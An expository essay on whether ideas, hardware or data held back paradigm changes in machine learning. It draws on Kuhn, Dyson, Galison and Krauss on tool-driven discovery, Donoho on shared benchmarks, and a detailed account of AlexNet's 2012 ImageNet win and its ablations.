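# Hardware, Data and Compute as Limits on Paradigm Change in Machine Learning

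## What a machine-learning paradigm is and what can hold one back

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI researchers have changed their minds more than once about which methods deserve most of their effort. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) divides this history into three eras. Until about 1987, most work went into symbolic programs, which apply explicit logical rules. From then until 2011, researchers adopted statistical methods. Neural networks with many layers ("deep learning") have dominated since 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

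People disagree about why such changes happen when they do. A change may come because somebody has a better idea, or because an input finally becomes available for an idea that has been around for years. An input is anything research needs besides ideas, such as chips, computing time, datasets, simulators or recordings of robots at work. The answer bears on how much researchers, or programs that do research, could still discover with the machines and data they already have.

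### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For a program that reads handwritten digits, the dataset, or collection of examples, might be MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small gray images, each labeled with the correct digit. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the formula as a list of 784 brightness values. The simplest network multiplies each brightness value by a parameter and adds up the products. It does this once for each digit from 0 to 9, with a different set of parameters each time, to give each digit a score. That takes 7,840 parameters, plus ten constants. A deep network stacks many such layers with a simple nonlinear step between them, so that later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones.

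The parameters start out random and the scores are useless. Training improves them by repeating a short loop. The program runs some examples through the formula and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. It then computes, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent:

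w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a parameter, L is the loss and η is the step size. In an example with one parameter, the formula is prediction = w × x, with x = 2, a correct answer of 6, and w starting at 1. The prediction is 2, and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The derivative, 2(wx − 6)x, is −16, so with η = 0.1 the parameter moves from 1 to 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2 and the loss has dropped to 0.64. Real networks do this for millions or billions of parameters at once. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute all the derivatives in a single pass from the last layer back to the first.

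Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. For example, multiplying a table of 100 images (100 rows and 784 columns) by a table of parameters (784 rows and 10 columns) gives a table of 1,000 scores. Each score takes 784 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 1.57 million floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and compute is the total number of FLOP that a job uses.

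No score in that table depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could calculate all 1,000 at once. An ordinary processor (CPU) has few such units. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can perform many calculations at once. This makes GPUs useful for training and running AI models, and USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US government commission wrote for Congress, describes them as widely used for both. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is more specialized and is designed for large matrix operations. GPUs and TPUs are both called accelerators.

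The small digit-reading network uses two or three billion FLOP for one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images, which takes a laptop about a second. The largest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is enough compute for roughly forty million billion such passes.

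Researchers keep the other 10,000 MNIST images out of training and use them to test the finished network. An arrangement like this becomes a benchmark when a whole field adopts it. A benchmark has a task, a fixed dataset split into training and test sets, a measure such as the percentage of errors, and usually a public ranking of results. An ablation is a different kind of test, in which researchers remove one component from a working system or restore its older version, retrain the system, and measure how far performance falls.

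### What counts as a paradigm

Thomas Kuhn gave the word paradigm its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A sympathetic reader found that the book used the word in at least twenty-two different ways, and in a 1969 postscript Kuhn reduced these to two. In the wide sense, a paradigm is all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares. In the narrow sense, which Kuhn thought the deeper one, it is a concrete solved problem that researchers use as a model for solving others. He called this an exemplar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. Kuhn called the ordinary work of solving those puzzles normal science. In a revolution, the community revises its shared commitments, including its exemplars.

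In machine learning, a paradigm is the set of methods, examples to follow and standards of success that most researchers share at a given time. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, is one such example. It gave researchers new questions, such as whether adding layers would help, along with a way to study them and an error rate to beat.

Machine learning does not fit Kuhn's account perfectly, because its old and new schools shared a measure of success. Kuhn expected standards to shift along with theories, leaving the two schools without a common measure. Koch and Peterson trace benchmarking to the late 1980s, when the US government, frustrated with the field's results, pushed it toward progress that funders could count. Deep learning then won on a kind of test that its rivals already accepted. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and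 Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a good deal of stigma around the approach and thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet its acceptance might have taken many more years. So an idea has to work and other researchers have to see that it works, and a missing input can prevent either.

However, the common measure can itself favor some methods over others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato, Noroozian et al., 2025) cites Koch and Peterson's observation that boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, all prominent statistical methods, faded quickly around 2014. Part of the proposed explanation is that accuracy contests favor methods that reliably improve as they grow. If so, a method can lose ground because of what the field chose to measure, even if it has other merits.

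Computer scientists use "paradigm shift" for changes of very different sizes. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, finds Kuhn's vocabulary used for both the arrival of deep learning in computer vision and prompting, which means steering a trained model with written instructions. This section distinguishes three sizes of change.

The largest kind of paradigm change is a new approach across the whole field. Before 2012, a typical vision researcher designed features by hand, such as summaries of the edge directions in each patch of an image, and trained only a small classifier on top. Deep learning made the features part of the trained formula. People who had spent careers designing features lost both their methods and the problems they worked on. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of this shift. That year, Yann LeCun,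 Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning. Kuhn would have seen this as a sign of a new paradigm, because he wanted historians to find the community before they looked for its paradigm.

A new architecture within an existing approach is a smaller change than a new paradigm. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward, so no step can start until the one before it finishes. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, compares all the words with one another in a few large matrix multiplications. Researchers who switched to transformers after 2017 rebuilt their models but kept the loss function, gradient descent and benchmark testing.

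Refinements, which are part of normal science, also leave the architecture unchanged. For example, a better optimizer (the rule that turns derivatives into parameter updates) might follow a running average of recent derivatives instead of only the latest one, so that training takes fewer steps.

Where to draw the line between larger and smaller changes is a matter of judgment. Kuhn held that a revolution "need not be a large change" and that the community undergoing it may have fewer than twenty-five members, so a new architecture can be a revolution for specialists in machine translation and a detail to everyone else. But the size of a change matters when weighing evidence. Finding a hundred better optimizers on the same rack of chips would provide little evidence about whether that rack could have supported the field's move from hand-designed features to learned ones.

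### Four hypotheses

If someone could send one parcel back to the machine-learning researchers of 1995 to make deep learning take over as early as possible, what should it contain?

If ideas were the limit in 1995, researchers lacked only the method, and a few later papers sent back to them would have supplied it. Their computers and data would have been good enough, or they would soon have assembled what they needed.

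If hardware is what holds a paradigm back, supplying chips would help and supplying papers would not. Hooker (2020) comes close to this position in *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that tooling has played a disproportionate role in deciding which ideas succeed, and she uses "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software.

If data or environments are the limit, the parcel should contain a million labeled photographs or, for a program that learns by acting, an environment. An environment is a program or physical setting in which the learner acts and something scores the result. Koch and Peterson combine this hypothesis with the one about hardware, arguing that deep learning prevailed "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it alone gained so much from large datasets and better computing technology.

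On the fourth hypothesis no parcel with only one of these things in it would have done much. Hooker borrows the name for this from Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families: by the Anna Karenina principle, a deficiency in any one of several factors is enough to doom an endeavor. As a formula, with each quantity measured against what the new method requires,

performance = min(ideas, hardware, data)

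so that raising one of the three achieves nothing while another is lower. The lowest is the limiting input, the one whose absence keeps an existing idea from working or from being seen to work. (When the lowest is ideas, no input is to blame.)

The fourth hypothesis is more compatible with the others than it looks. If a breakthrough needs every factor to be present, whichever arrives last will appear to have caused it, and that may be chips in one decade and photographs in another. Hooker can hold both of her claims without contradiction, since hardware could usually be the last of several necessary factors to arrive. The positions differ on whether the same factor keeps arriving last. Someone who expects it to can forecast the next paradigm change by watching the supply of that factor, while anyone else has to look at each case.

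### Telling them apart

The most obvious evidence that something held a paradigm back is the delay between an idea and its success. If a method went unused for decades and then succeeded almost unchanged, something other than the method itself was presumably holding it back. Hooker writes that most of the algorithmic parts of deep learning had existed for decades before the field accepted it. But the length of the delay depends on the starting date. She dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, its reinvention to 1976 and again to 1988, and its use with the kind of layered image network that won ImageNet in 2012 to 1989. The delay until 2012 is therefore 49 years if counted from the first date and 23 if counted from the last. Hooker also says only that most of the parts existed. If the missing parts were small ideas, some of the delay was due to the time it took to develop them.

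Early attempts that failed can be more informative, if somebody recorded why they failed. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but never built it, partly because, as Hooker notes, he had trouble making parts to the required precision. Its basic concepts, such as the stored program and conditional branching, were not rediscovered until a century later. It is harder to tell why a neural network performed poorly in 1992, because too little data, too little compute and a badly chosen step size can all produce the same high error rate.

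Ablations get around this by making the comparison on purpose. Suppose that an old method on old inputs makes 30 errors per hundred images, and a new method on new inputs makes 20. (The numbers are invented.) Those two results cannot say where the ten points came from. Two mixed runs can:

| New method, old inputs | Old method, new inputs | What held the old system back |
|---|---|---|
| 21 errors | 29 errors | Mostly ideas |
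| 29 errors | 21 errors | Mostly inputs |
| 29 errors | 29 errors | Both, since neither works alone |
| 21 errors | 21 errors | Either one would have been enough |

In the third row, removing the new method from the finished system raises the errors from 20 to 29, and removing the new inputs instead also raises them to 29. One experimenter can therefore honestly credit the method with nine-tenths of the gain while another credits the inputs with nine-tenths, and anyone who reads only one of the two papers will be misled. Mixed runs also depend on somebody adjusting the old method to its new circumstances as carefully as the new one was adjusted, and few researchers have much reason to do so.

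If every entrant in a contest has the same data, chips and number of hours, differences in the results come from method and from patience in tuning. An ordinary benchmark fixes only some of these inputs. The ImageNet contest, for example, gave entrants the same training images but left them to use their own computers. Even a strict contest favors methods that suit the allotted resources, so a method that would do better than the others with a hundred times the compute may come last.

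The weakest evidence is also the most common, namely that a breakthrough came soon after some input became cheap. Nearly everything in this field has been growing at once. Inside Privacy attributes AI's recent advance to more compute, better algorithms and larger, better datasets all together, with compute growing exponentially since 2012. Let the logarithms of compute, data and the quality of methods rise at steady rates c, d and m, and let their true effects on performance be α, β and γ. Performance at time t is then

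P(t) = (αc + βd + γm) · t

and the historical record reveals only the sum in the brackets. Any split of the credit that preserves the sum fits equally well, including one that gives all of it to a single factor. Only departures from the common trend carry information, such as a year in which chips stalled and methods did not.

The success of an idea can also lead to new hardware. USCC dates Google's first deployment of its TPUs to 2015, three years after AlexNet. Some advances involve both a new idea and more compute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits much of the past year's progress to techniques that let a system use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers.

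Histories that start from successes and look for whatever arrived just before them seldom count the machines that changed little. Hooker lists several special-purpose computers from the 1980s and 1990s that set off no revolution in neural networks. One was the Connection Machine of 1985, whose maker went bankrupt after its initial military funding ran out. The largest paradigm changes are also few, and nobody can rerun 2012 with different chips. Hooker concedes that her own thesis faces this problem, since it is hard to model whether a given idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

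## Whether scientific revolutions start from tools or from ideas

The older sciences have been through many more upheavals than machine learning has, and people have long argued about what set them off.

### The dispute

In Kuhn's account, a revolution begins within normal science, when researchers working on the usual puzzles get a result that their paradigm gave them no reason to expect. Kuhn called such a result an anomaly. Researchers explain most anomalies or set them aside. But when the best people in the field fail for long enough to resolve an important one, they lose confidence, rival versions of the theory multiply, and the field is in crisis. A revolution follows if researchers adopt a new theory that handles the anomaly and gives them new puzzles. Instruments matter in this account mostly as sources of anomalies. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after a screen in his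 laboratory glowed while he was running a discharge tube. The glow counted as an anomaly because Röntgen knew that the screen should have stayed dark.

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought, contrary to Kuhn, that scientific revolutions usually start from tools rather than ideas. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997) he counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in 500 years: quantum mechanics and those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions, including Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-rays to find the structure of large biological molecules. In a passage quoted in *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century*, he wrote that a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers new things that then have to be explained. Dyson made the case again in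 *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012), which argues, according to the summary in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do.

The counts are rough, since Dyson gave no rule for where one revolution ends and another begins. He was also unfair to Kuhn. Dyson said in a talk, excerpted in Rickard's *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions* (2022), that Kuhn based his whole idea of a revolution on quantum mechanics, but Kuhn's book spends far more time on Copernicus, Newton and Lavoisier.

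Peter Galison, a historian of physics, argues that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own turning points, contrary to the assumption that everything in a science changes at once. These turning points rarely coincide, so when one of the three changes abruptly, the other two hold the field together, like rows of bricks with staggered joints. His *Image and Logic* (1997) follows two groups of twentieth-century physicists, one building detectors that photograph single events and the other building electronic counters that gather statistics on many. Charles Wilson, for instance, developed the cloud chamber, which makes particle tracks visible, out of an attempt to imitate real clouds, and had it working by 1911. Physicists kept using cloud chambers through the arrival of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and Carl Anderson found the positron with one in 1932.

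Derek de Solla Price, another historian of science, went further. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) credits him with arguing that new laboratory tools and techniques frequently come before new theories and dictate them. Dyson was more moderate than his counts suggest. Quotewise quotes him as saying that Kuhn's picture and Galison's are both true but incomplete.

### A case on each side

X-ray crystallography is the best case for tools. When X-rays hit a crystal, each layer of atoms reflects a little of the beam, and the reflections reinforce one another only at angles where

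nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. Anyone who knows the wavelength and measures the angle can calculate the distance. With a wavelength of 0.154 nanometers, a spot at 13.1 degrees means a distance of 0.34 nanometers, which is the distance between neighboring pairs of bases in DNA. Visible light cannot show this, because its wavelength is more than a thousand times longer than that distance.

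X-ray diffraction was necessary for discovering the structure of DNA, but it was far from sufficient. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling took X-ray pictures of DNA in 1952, and James Watson and Francis Crick relied on measurements from such pictures when they built their double helix the next year. The chemist Linus Pauling had poorer pictures, which may explain why he published an incorrect structure with three strands. But Max von Laue had introduced X-ray diffraction in 1912, 41 years before the double helix. In between, researchers built better X-ray sources, learned to prepare DNA fibers, and worked out what pattern a helix should make. Watson and Crick also needed Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine.

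General relativity is the best case for ideas. Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and he spent eight years turning this into a theory of gravity. The mathematics of curved spaces already existed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it. He first tested the theory on an old problem. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows, and Urbain Le Verrier had reported a discrepancy of this kind in 1859. General relativity gives an extra shift on each orbit of

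Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the size and elongation of the orbit. Mercury's values give about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, and with 415 orbits in a century that comes to 43. Einstein had nothing to adjust and needed no new instrument.

### Counting discoveries

Both sides can keep citing cases like these. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Alexander Krauss (2024) instead compiled 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 more from seven books listing great scientists and discoveries. He used each discovery's main publication to record whether the discoverers made observations, ran an experiment, tested a hypothesis, or used a sophisticated method or instrument. Only 71% of the discoveries involved observation, experiment and hypothesis testing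 together. Every Nobel discovery involved a sophisticated method or instrument, and Krauss concludes that such tools are necessary for discovery in contemporary science.

Krauss's claim depends heavily on what he counts as a tool. He includes mathematics, so Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes, which involved no observation or experiment, counts as a discovery made with a tool. By that standard, general relativity would count too. Every theorist in physics uses mathematics, so under this definition nothing could count against the claim.

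His sample also contains only successes. To find out whether tools set discoveries apart, someone would have to compare discoverers with everybody else:

P(tool | discovery) / P(tool | no discovery)

Krauss finds that every discovery studied used tools such as statistics or a centrifuge. If nearly every routine laboratory paper uses them too, knowing that a researcher uses such tools barely helps predict whether they will make a discovery.

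Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, makes the more interesting claim that *new* tools matter. He traces more than 350 scientific fields and finds that they consistently began with a new method or tool. But about a quarter of these fields, such as X-ray crystallography and laser physics, are themselves methods, so it is hard to see how they could have started any other way. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* uses the same kind of data to argue against Kuhn, reporting that scientists have abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries. A low figure was to be expected, because prize committees and textbook authors seldom honor theories that scientists have since abandoned.

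A much larger count avoids the problem of looking only at successful research. For *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a program to recognize papers whose main contribution is a method, and ran it on more than 3 million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Among the most-cited 1%, it grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year from 1988 to 1991, as personal computers were spreading through laboratories. Cheap computers may well have caused the faster growth, although several other things changed in those years too. The same data also give a reason not to overstate the importance of methods, since methods papers make up between 30% and 50% of the total at every level of citation, including the least-cited 1%, so a great many new methods have little influence.

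In 2023, Erin Leahey and colleagues sorted 2,540 articles featured in essays on "citation classics" by whether each introduced a new method, theory or result, as *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) recounts. They suggest that new methods tend to displace earlier work because the methods carry over easily to other problems. This study also covers only successful articles, but it is closer to the comparison needed to resolve the dispute because it compares methods with theories.

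### Simultaneous discovery

Timing provides a different kind of evidence. If several people independently make the same discovery within a few years, after nobody had made it for centuries, something probably changed shortly before. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922). In one of them, Galileo, Thomas Harriot, Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner all discovered sunspots through telescopes in about 1610 and 1611, within three years of the telescope's first appearance. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 multiple discoveries, 179 with two independent discoverers and 51 with three, and came to think of multiple discovery as the normal case.

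The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Let n people be in a position to make a discovery, each with a chance r of making it in a given year, and let news of it take w years to spread. Once one person has made it, the chance that at least one other does so before hearing about it is roughly

1 − e^(−(n−1)rw)

Suppose 20 people each have a 5% chance per year of making a discovery, and news of it takes two years to travel. Once one of them makes it, there is about an 85% chance that at least one of the others will make it independently before the news arrives. In Europe, each astronomer's yearly chance of discovering sunspots was close to zero before the telescope and high afterwards.

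But a new idea can raise r just as a new lens can. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and both credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a non-Euclidean geometry around 1830 with pen and paper. Simultaneous discovery therefore strongly suggests that some missing condition had arrived, but gives little indication of whether that condition was a tool or an idea.

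Chance also accounts for some multiple discoveries. Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 368 apples are chosen by one person and 264 by two or more. About four in ten of the apples that anyone picks are therefore "multiple discoveries", even though nothing in the orchard has recently changed.

Cases where people had the tool without the idea, or the idea without the tool, are more helpful. Johannes Kepler saw a sunspot in 1607, the year before the telescope appeared, by letting sunlight through a small hole onto paper. He took it for Mercury crossing the Sun. Chinese astronomers had recorded sunspots with the naked eye for well over a thousand years. The telescope made sunspots hard to miss, but people could see them without it, and could also misunderstand what they saw. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) makes a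 similar point about modern astronomy. New technology gives astronomers new places to look, but much also depends on observers not dismissing a strange result as an instrument fault.

Krauss argues in *Predictable serendipity* (2026) that discoveries credited to luck usually come soon after a new instrument, and that other researchers with the same instrument could have made them. His argument fits the discovery of sunspots and X-rays well, but not that of the double helix.

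### Where tools come from

A defender of Kuhn can reply that tools come out of paradigms. Kuhn pointed out that scientists who choose a piece of apparatus already assume that only certain kinds of things will turn up. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, for example, and later physicists used his theory to work out what to build and how sensitive it had to be. The detector that registered the waves in 2015 measured a change in distance of one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton, according to Krauss (2026) in *Discovery tools*. Nobody would have built an instrument that sensitive without a theory that predicted the waves.

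Krauss disagrees about the general pattern. He finds that the inventors of the ten tools scientists used most in Nobel discoveries were mostly trying to overcome the defects of earlier tools. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope could not do what he wanted, and Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, to overcome the limits of the ultracentrifuge.

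Some other entries on his list fit less well. Von Laue was a theorist who reasoned that if X-rays were waves and crystals were regular lattices of atoms, crystals ought to scatter X-rays in a pattern. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping then did the experiment. Charles Townes's maser, the forerunner of the laser, depends on stimulated emission, which Einstein had worked out on paper decades earlier.

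Krauss's cost figures also support the view that revolutions start from ideas more than he suggests. Most of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Kary Mullis developed the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which turns a small sample of DNA into millions of copies, with a test tube, some simple reagents and a source of heat. If the materials were that ordinary, Mullis's contribution was an idea, even though it reached thousands of other biologists as a tool. Biologists could have used PCR a few years earlier if someone had described it to them, whereas physicists given a description of the gravitational-wave detector would still have needed its lasers and mirrors.

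### The telescope in machine learning

Several tools in machine learning serve part of the purpose that telescopes serve in astronomy. Accelerators let researchers observe how networks behave at sizes far larger than anyone could train before. Shared datasets and benchmarks let them measure differences between methods that they would otherwise have to argue about. Software that computes derivatives automatically lets a student test a design in an afternoon, when the algebra alone once took days.

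The telescope is only a partial analogy for the computer in machine learning. Jupiter had moons before Galileo looked at it, but a trained network does not exist until a computer has trained it, and it needs a computer to run. Aviation is a closer match. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel in 1901 as an instrument for studying wings, and a light gasoline engine as part of the aircraft they flew in 1903. An accelerator fills both roles, since researchers use it to study networks and the networks also run on it.

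Results from new hardware are harder to interpret in machine learning than in astronomy. Astronomers who see a new moon of Jupiter through a larger telescope have learned something about the planet, but engineers who get a better score with more accelerators may have learned something about networks or may only have built a bigger one. Changing the chip can also change which kind of network does best, whereas different telescopes show the same moons.

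Machine translation has been through both kinds of progress. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google presented a system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. Its language model estimated how likely a word was from the few words before it. Each equal step up in accuracy took a doubling of the training text:

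accuracy ≈ a + b · log₂(words)

By 2007 Google had trained a language model for its translation system on 2 trillion words, about as much text as some large language models of 2023 used. The system improved for a decade but remained a lookup table of phrases until neural networks abruptly replaced it. Saphra and colleagues say that new hardware made the change possible, and it probably did. But the old method already had an enormous amount of text, so it clearly lacked something other than text.

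Simultaneous discoveries in machine learning are mixed evidence too. Several groups trained image networks on GPUs in the years just before 2012, as one would expect if the chips had recently become good enough. But two groups also independently published the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples, within about a month of each other in the winter of 2013–14. Small images such as handwritten digits were enough to demonstrate it, which suggests that shared ideas mattered more than new machines. The inventions of backpropagation that Hooker lists came more than a decade apart, too far to count as simultaneous.

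### Donoho on shared data, code and contests

The statistician David Donoho thinks deep learning usually gets too much credit for the speed of recent progress. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he attributes that speed to three habits: researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on benchmarks. When all three are in place, a researcher can start rerunning a rival's experiment within minutes, change one thing and post the new score. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility.

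He argues that the effect disappears without shared data, shared code or a defined task with a score. Contestants for the $1 million Netflix prize had common data and a score to beat, but they generally did not share their code, so others could not build on it. Clinical researchers often publish their methods but cannot release patients' records. Scientists who share data and code without a defined task have no common score to improve.

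Donoho also claims that deep learning was replaceable. If AlexNet had not won in 2012, he thinks, the same habits and billions of dollars would have raised some other method to a similar position. He points to a design that needs less computation, is more mathematically coherent, and could have matched AlexNet's improvement. But researchers learned this only later, so it is weak evidence about what anyone could have entered in 2012. His claim also depends on other methods continuing to improve with more data and money, which Koch and Peterson doubt.

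Protein-structure prediction is an awkward case for Donoho. The field has run a regular contest, CASP, for three decades, and he himself says that performance jumped when people brought in ideas from machine learning. The contest had run for many years without producing such a jump, though it made this one easy to see and trust.

Donoho's argument also implies that progress should slow when companies stop sharing. Several leading companies now publish little of the code or data behind their best models, yet they have continued to improve them. Sharing freely among their own employees may be enough. They also have a great deal of hardware, and a shared experiment is only useful to people who can afford the computing time to run it. Donoho does take hardware into account. He estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when smartphones arrived, with a further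 factor of 1,000 from GPUs and better ways of organizing the work.

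## Which ingredients produced the 2012 deep-learning breakthrough

Donoho's claim that another method could have taken AlexNet's place depends on what gave AlexNet its lead. Its makers measured the effects of some ingredients, and the years before 2012 provide rough tests of several others.

### The contest and the network

The 2012 ImageNet contest gave entrants about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

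Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with their adviser Geoffrey Hinton. As Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, it has 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of parameters, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it can detect an edge wherever the edge happens to be. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors:

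96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 parameters

AlexNet's first convolutional layer produces 290,400 outputs from 150,528 input values. If every output had its own parameter for every input, the layer would need about 44 billion parameters. The network's last three layers do connect every input to every output, and they hold most of its 60 million parameters.

Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards and made roughly 90 passes through the photographs. The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. The computer was in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to Hsu's history for the Computer History Museum, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025).

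The winning score came from seven networks. A single network trained only on the contest's photographs had a top-5 error of 18.2%, 8 points lower than the runner-up, which had itself averaged several classifiers. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced the error to 16.4%, and adding two networks that had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images reduced it by about one more point.

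### What the ablations found

Older networks usually passed each weighted sum x through the function tanh(x), which flattens for large inputs. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(x), or about 0.01 at x = 3, so backpropagation through a neuron with that input shrinks the training signal about a hundredfold. AlexNet instead used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), whose derivative is 1 for every positive input.

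Training AlexNet also required preventing overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images and does badly on new ones. Each label picked out one of 1,000 categories and so carried log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits of information, which gave the whole training set some 12 million bits of labels for 60 million parameters. Dropout reduced overfitting by switching off a random half of the neurons in two of the last layers at each training step, so that no neuron could depend on particular partners. Data augmentation also helped by creating extra training images through cropping, mirroring and recoloring the originals.

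The paper gives these measurements, where top-1 error counts only the program's first guess:

| Component | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | A smaller test network reached 25% training error six times faster |
| Two cards instead of a network with half as many filters on one | 1.7 points off top-1 error, 1.2 off top-5 |
| Scaling each neuron's output by its neighbors' activity | 1.4 points off top-1, 1.2 off top-5 |
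| Overlapping the regions that a layer summarizes | 0.4 points off top-1, 0.3 off top-5 |
| Recoloring the training images | Over 1 point off top-1 |
| Any one of the middle convolutional layers | About 2 points off top-1 |

The three top-5 effects add up to 2.7 points, about a third of the 8-point lead, though they may overlap. The table leaves out dropout and the cropping and mirroring of training images, which probably mattered more. Krizhevsky and his coauthors report "substantial overfitting" when either was removed, but they give no error rates. Cropping and mirroring multiplied the training set by 2,048, though most of the new images were near-copies. Without the added images, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

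All these ablations still used the ImageNet photographs and graphics cards. The team published no experiments that would separate the effect of ideas from that of data and hardware, such as enlarging a 1990s design to AlexNet's size or training AlexNet on a few thousand images. The comparison between networks trained on one and two cards comes closest to testing hardware, but it understates the benefit of the second card because the one-card network had more than half as many parameters as the two-card network.

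"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reported that all the team's experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available." Error rates fell by a further factor of three by 2015. But in an epilogue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credited extra layers and "a host of technical advances" along with better hardware, so the effect of waiting alone was never fairly tested.

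### Where the photographs and the chips came from

Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet as a new professor at Princeton, when 9,000 pictures was a respectable size for a dataset. She had built one of that size, Caltech 101, largely by hand. For ImageNet, she chose about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, keeping only nouns for things that people can see and count. Her team searched the web for pictures of each and needed people to check the results. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, reduced the time to two years, with three people looking at each of 14 million images.

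ImageNet could not have been built much earlier at that price, since it needed a large supply of photographs on the web and a marketplace for small jobs. But other groups had access to both and did not build it. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far," and the conference accepted the finished dataset as a poster instead of a talk. AlexNet therefore depended on a dataset built on an unpopular idea, that vision programs were limited more by a shortage of images than by a shortage of clever algorithms.

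The chips were graphics cards, designed for video games. They have hundreds of small arithmetic units because a game has to compute the color of millions of pixels many times a second. Before 2007, anyone who wanted to use those units for science had to write the calculation as a drawing task, for instance by storing numbers as pixel colors. Nvidia's CUDA, announced in 2006 and released in 2007, made this workaround unnecessary. A programmer writes a kernel, a short program for one small piece of the job, and the card runs many copies at once on different data. In the digit-reading example from the first section, each copy could calculate one of the 1,000 scores.

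Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, intended CUDA, the company's platform for general computing on graphics cards, for weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Few people wanted CUDA at first, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. The cards kept improving anyway because gamers paid for them. A convolutional network program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480, released in 2010, than on a GTX 285.

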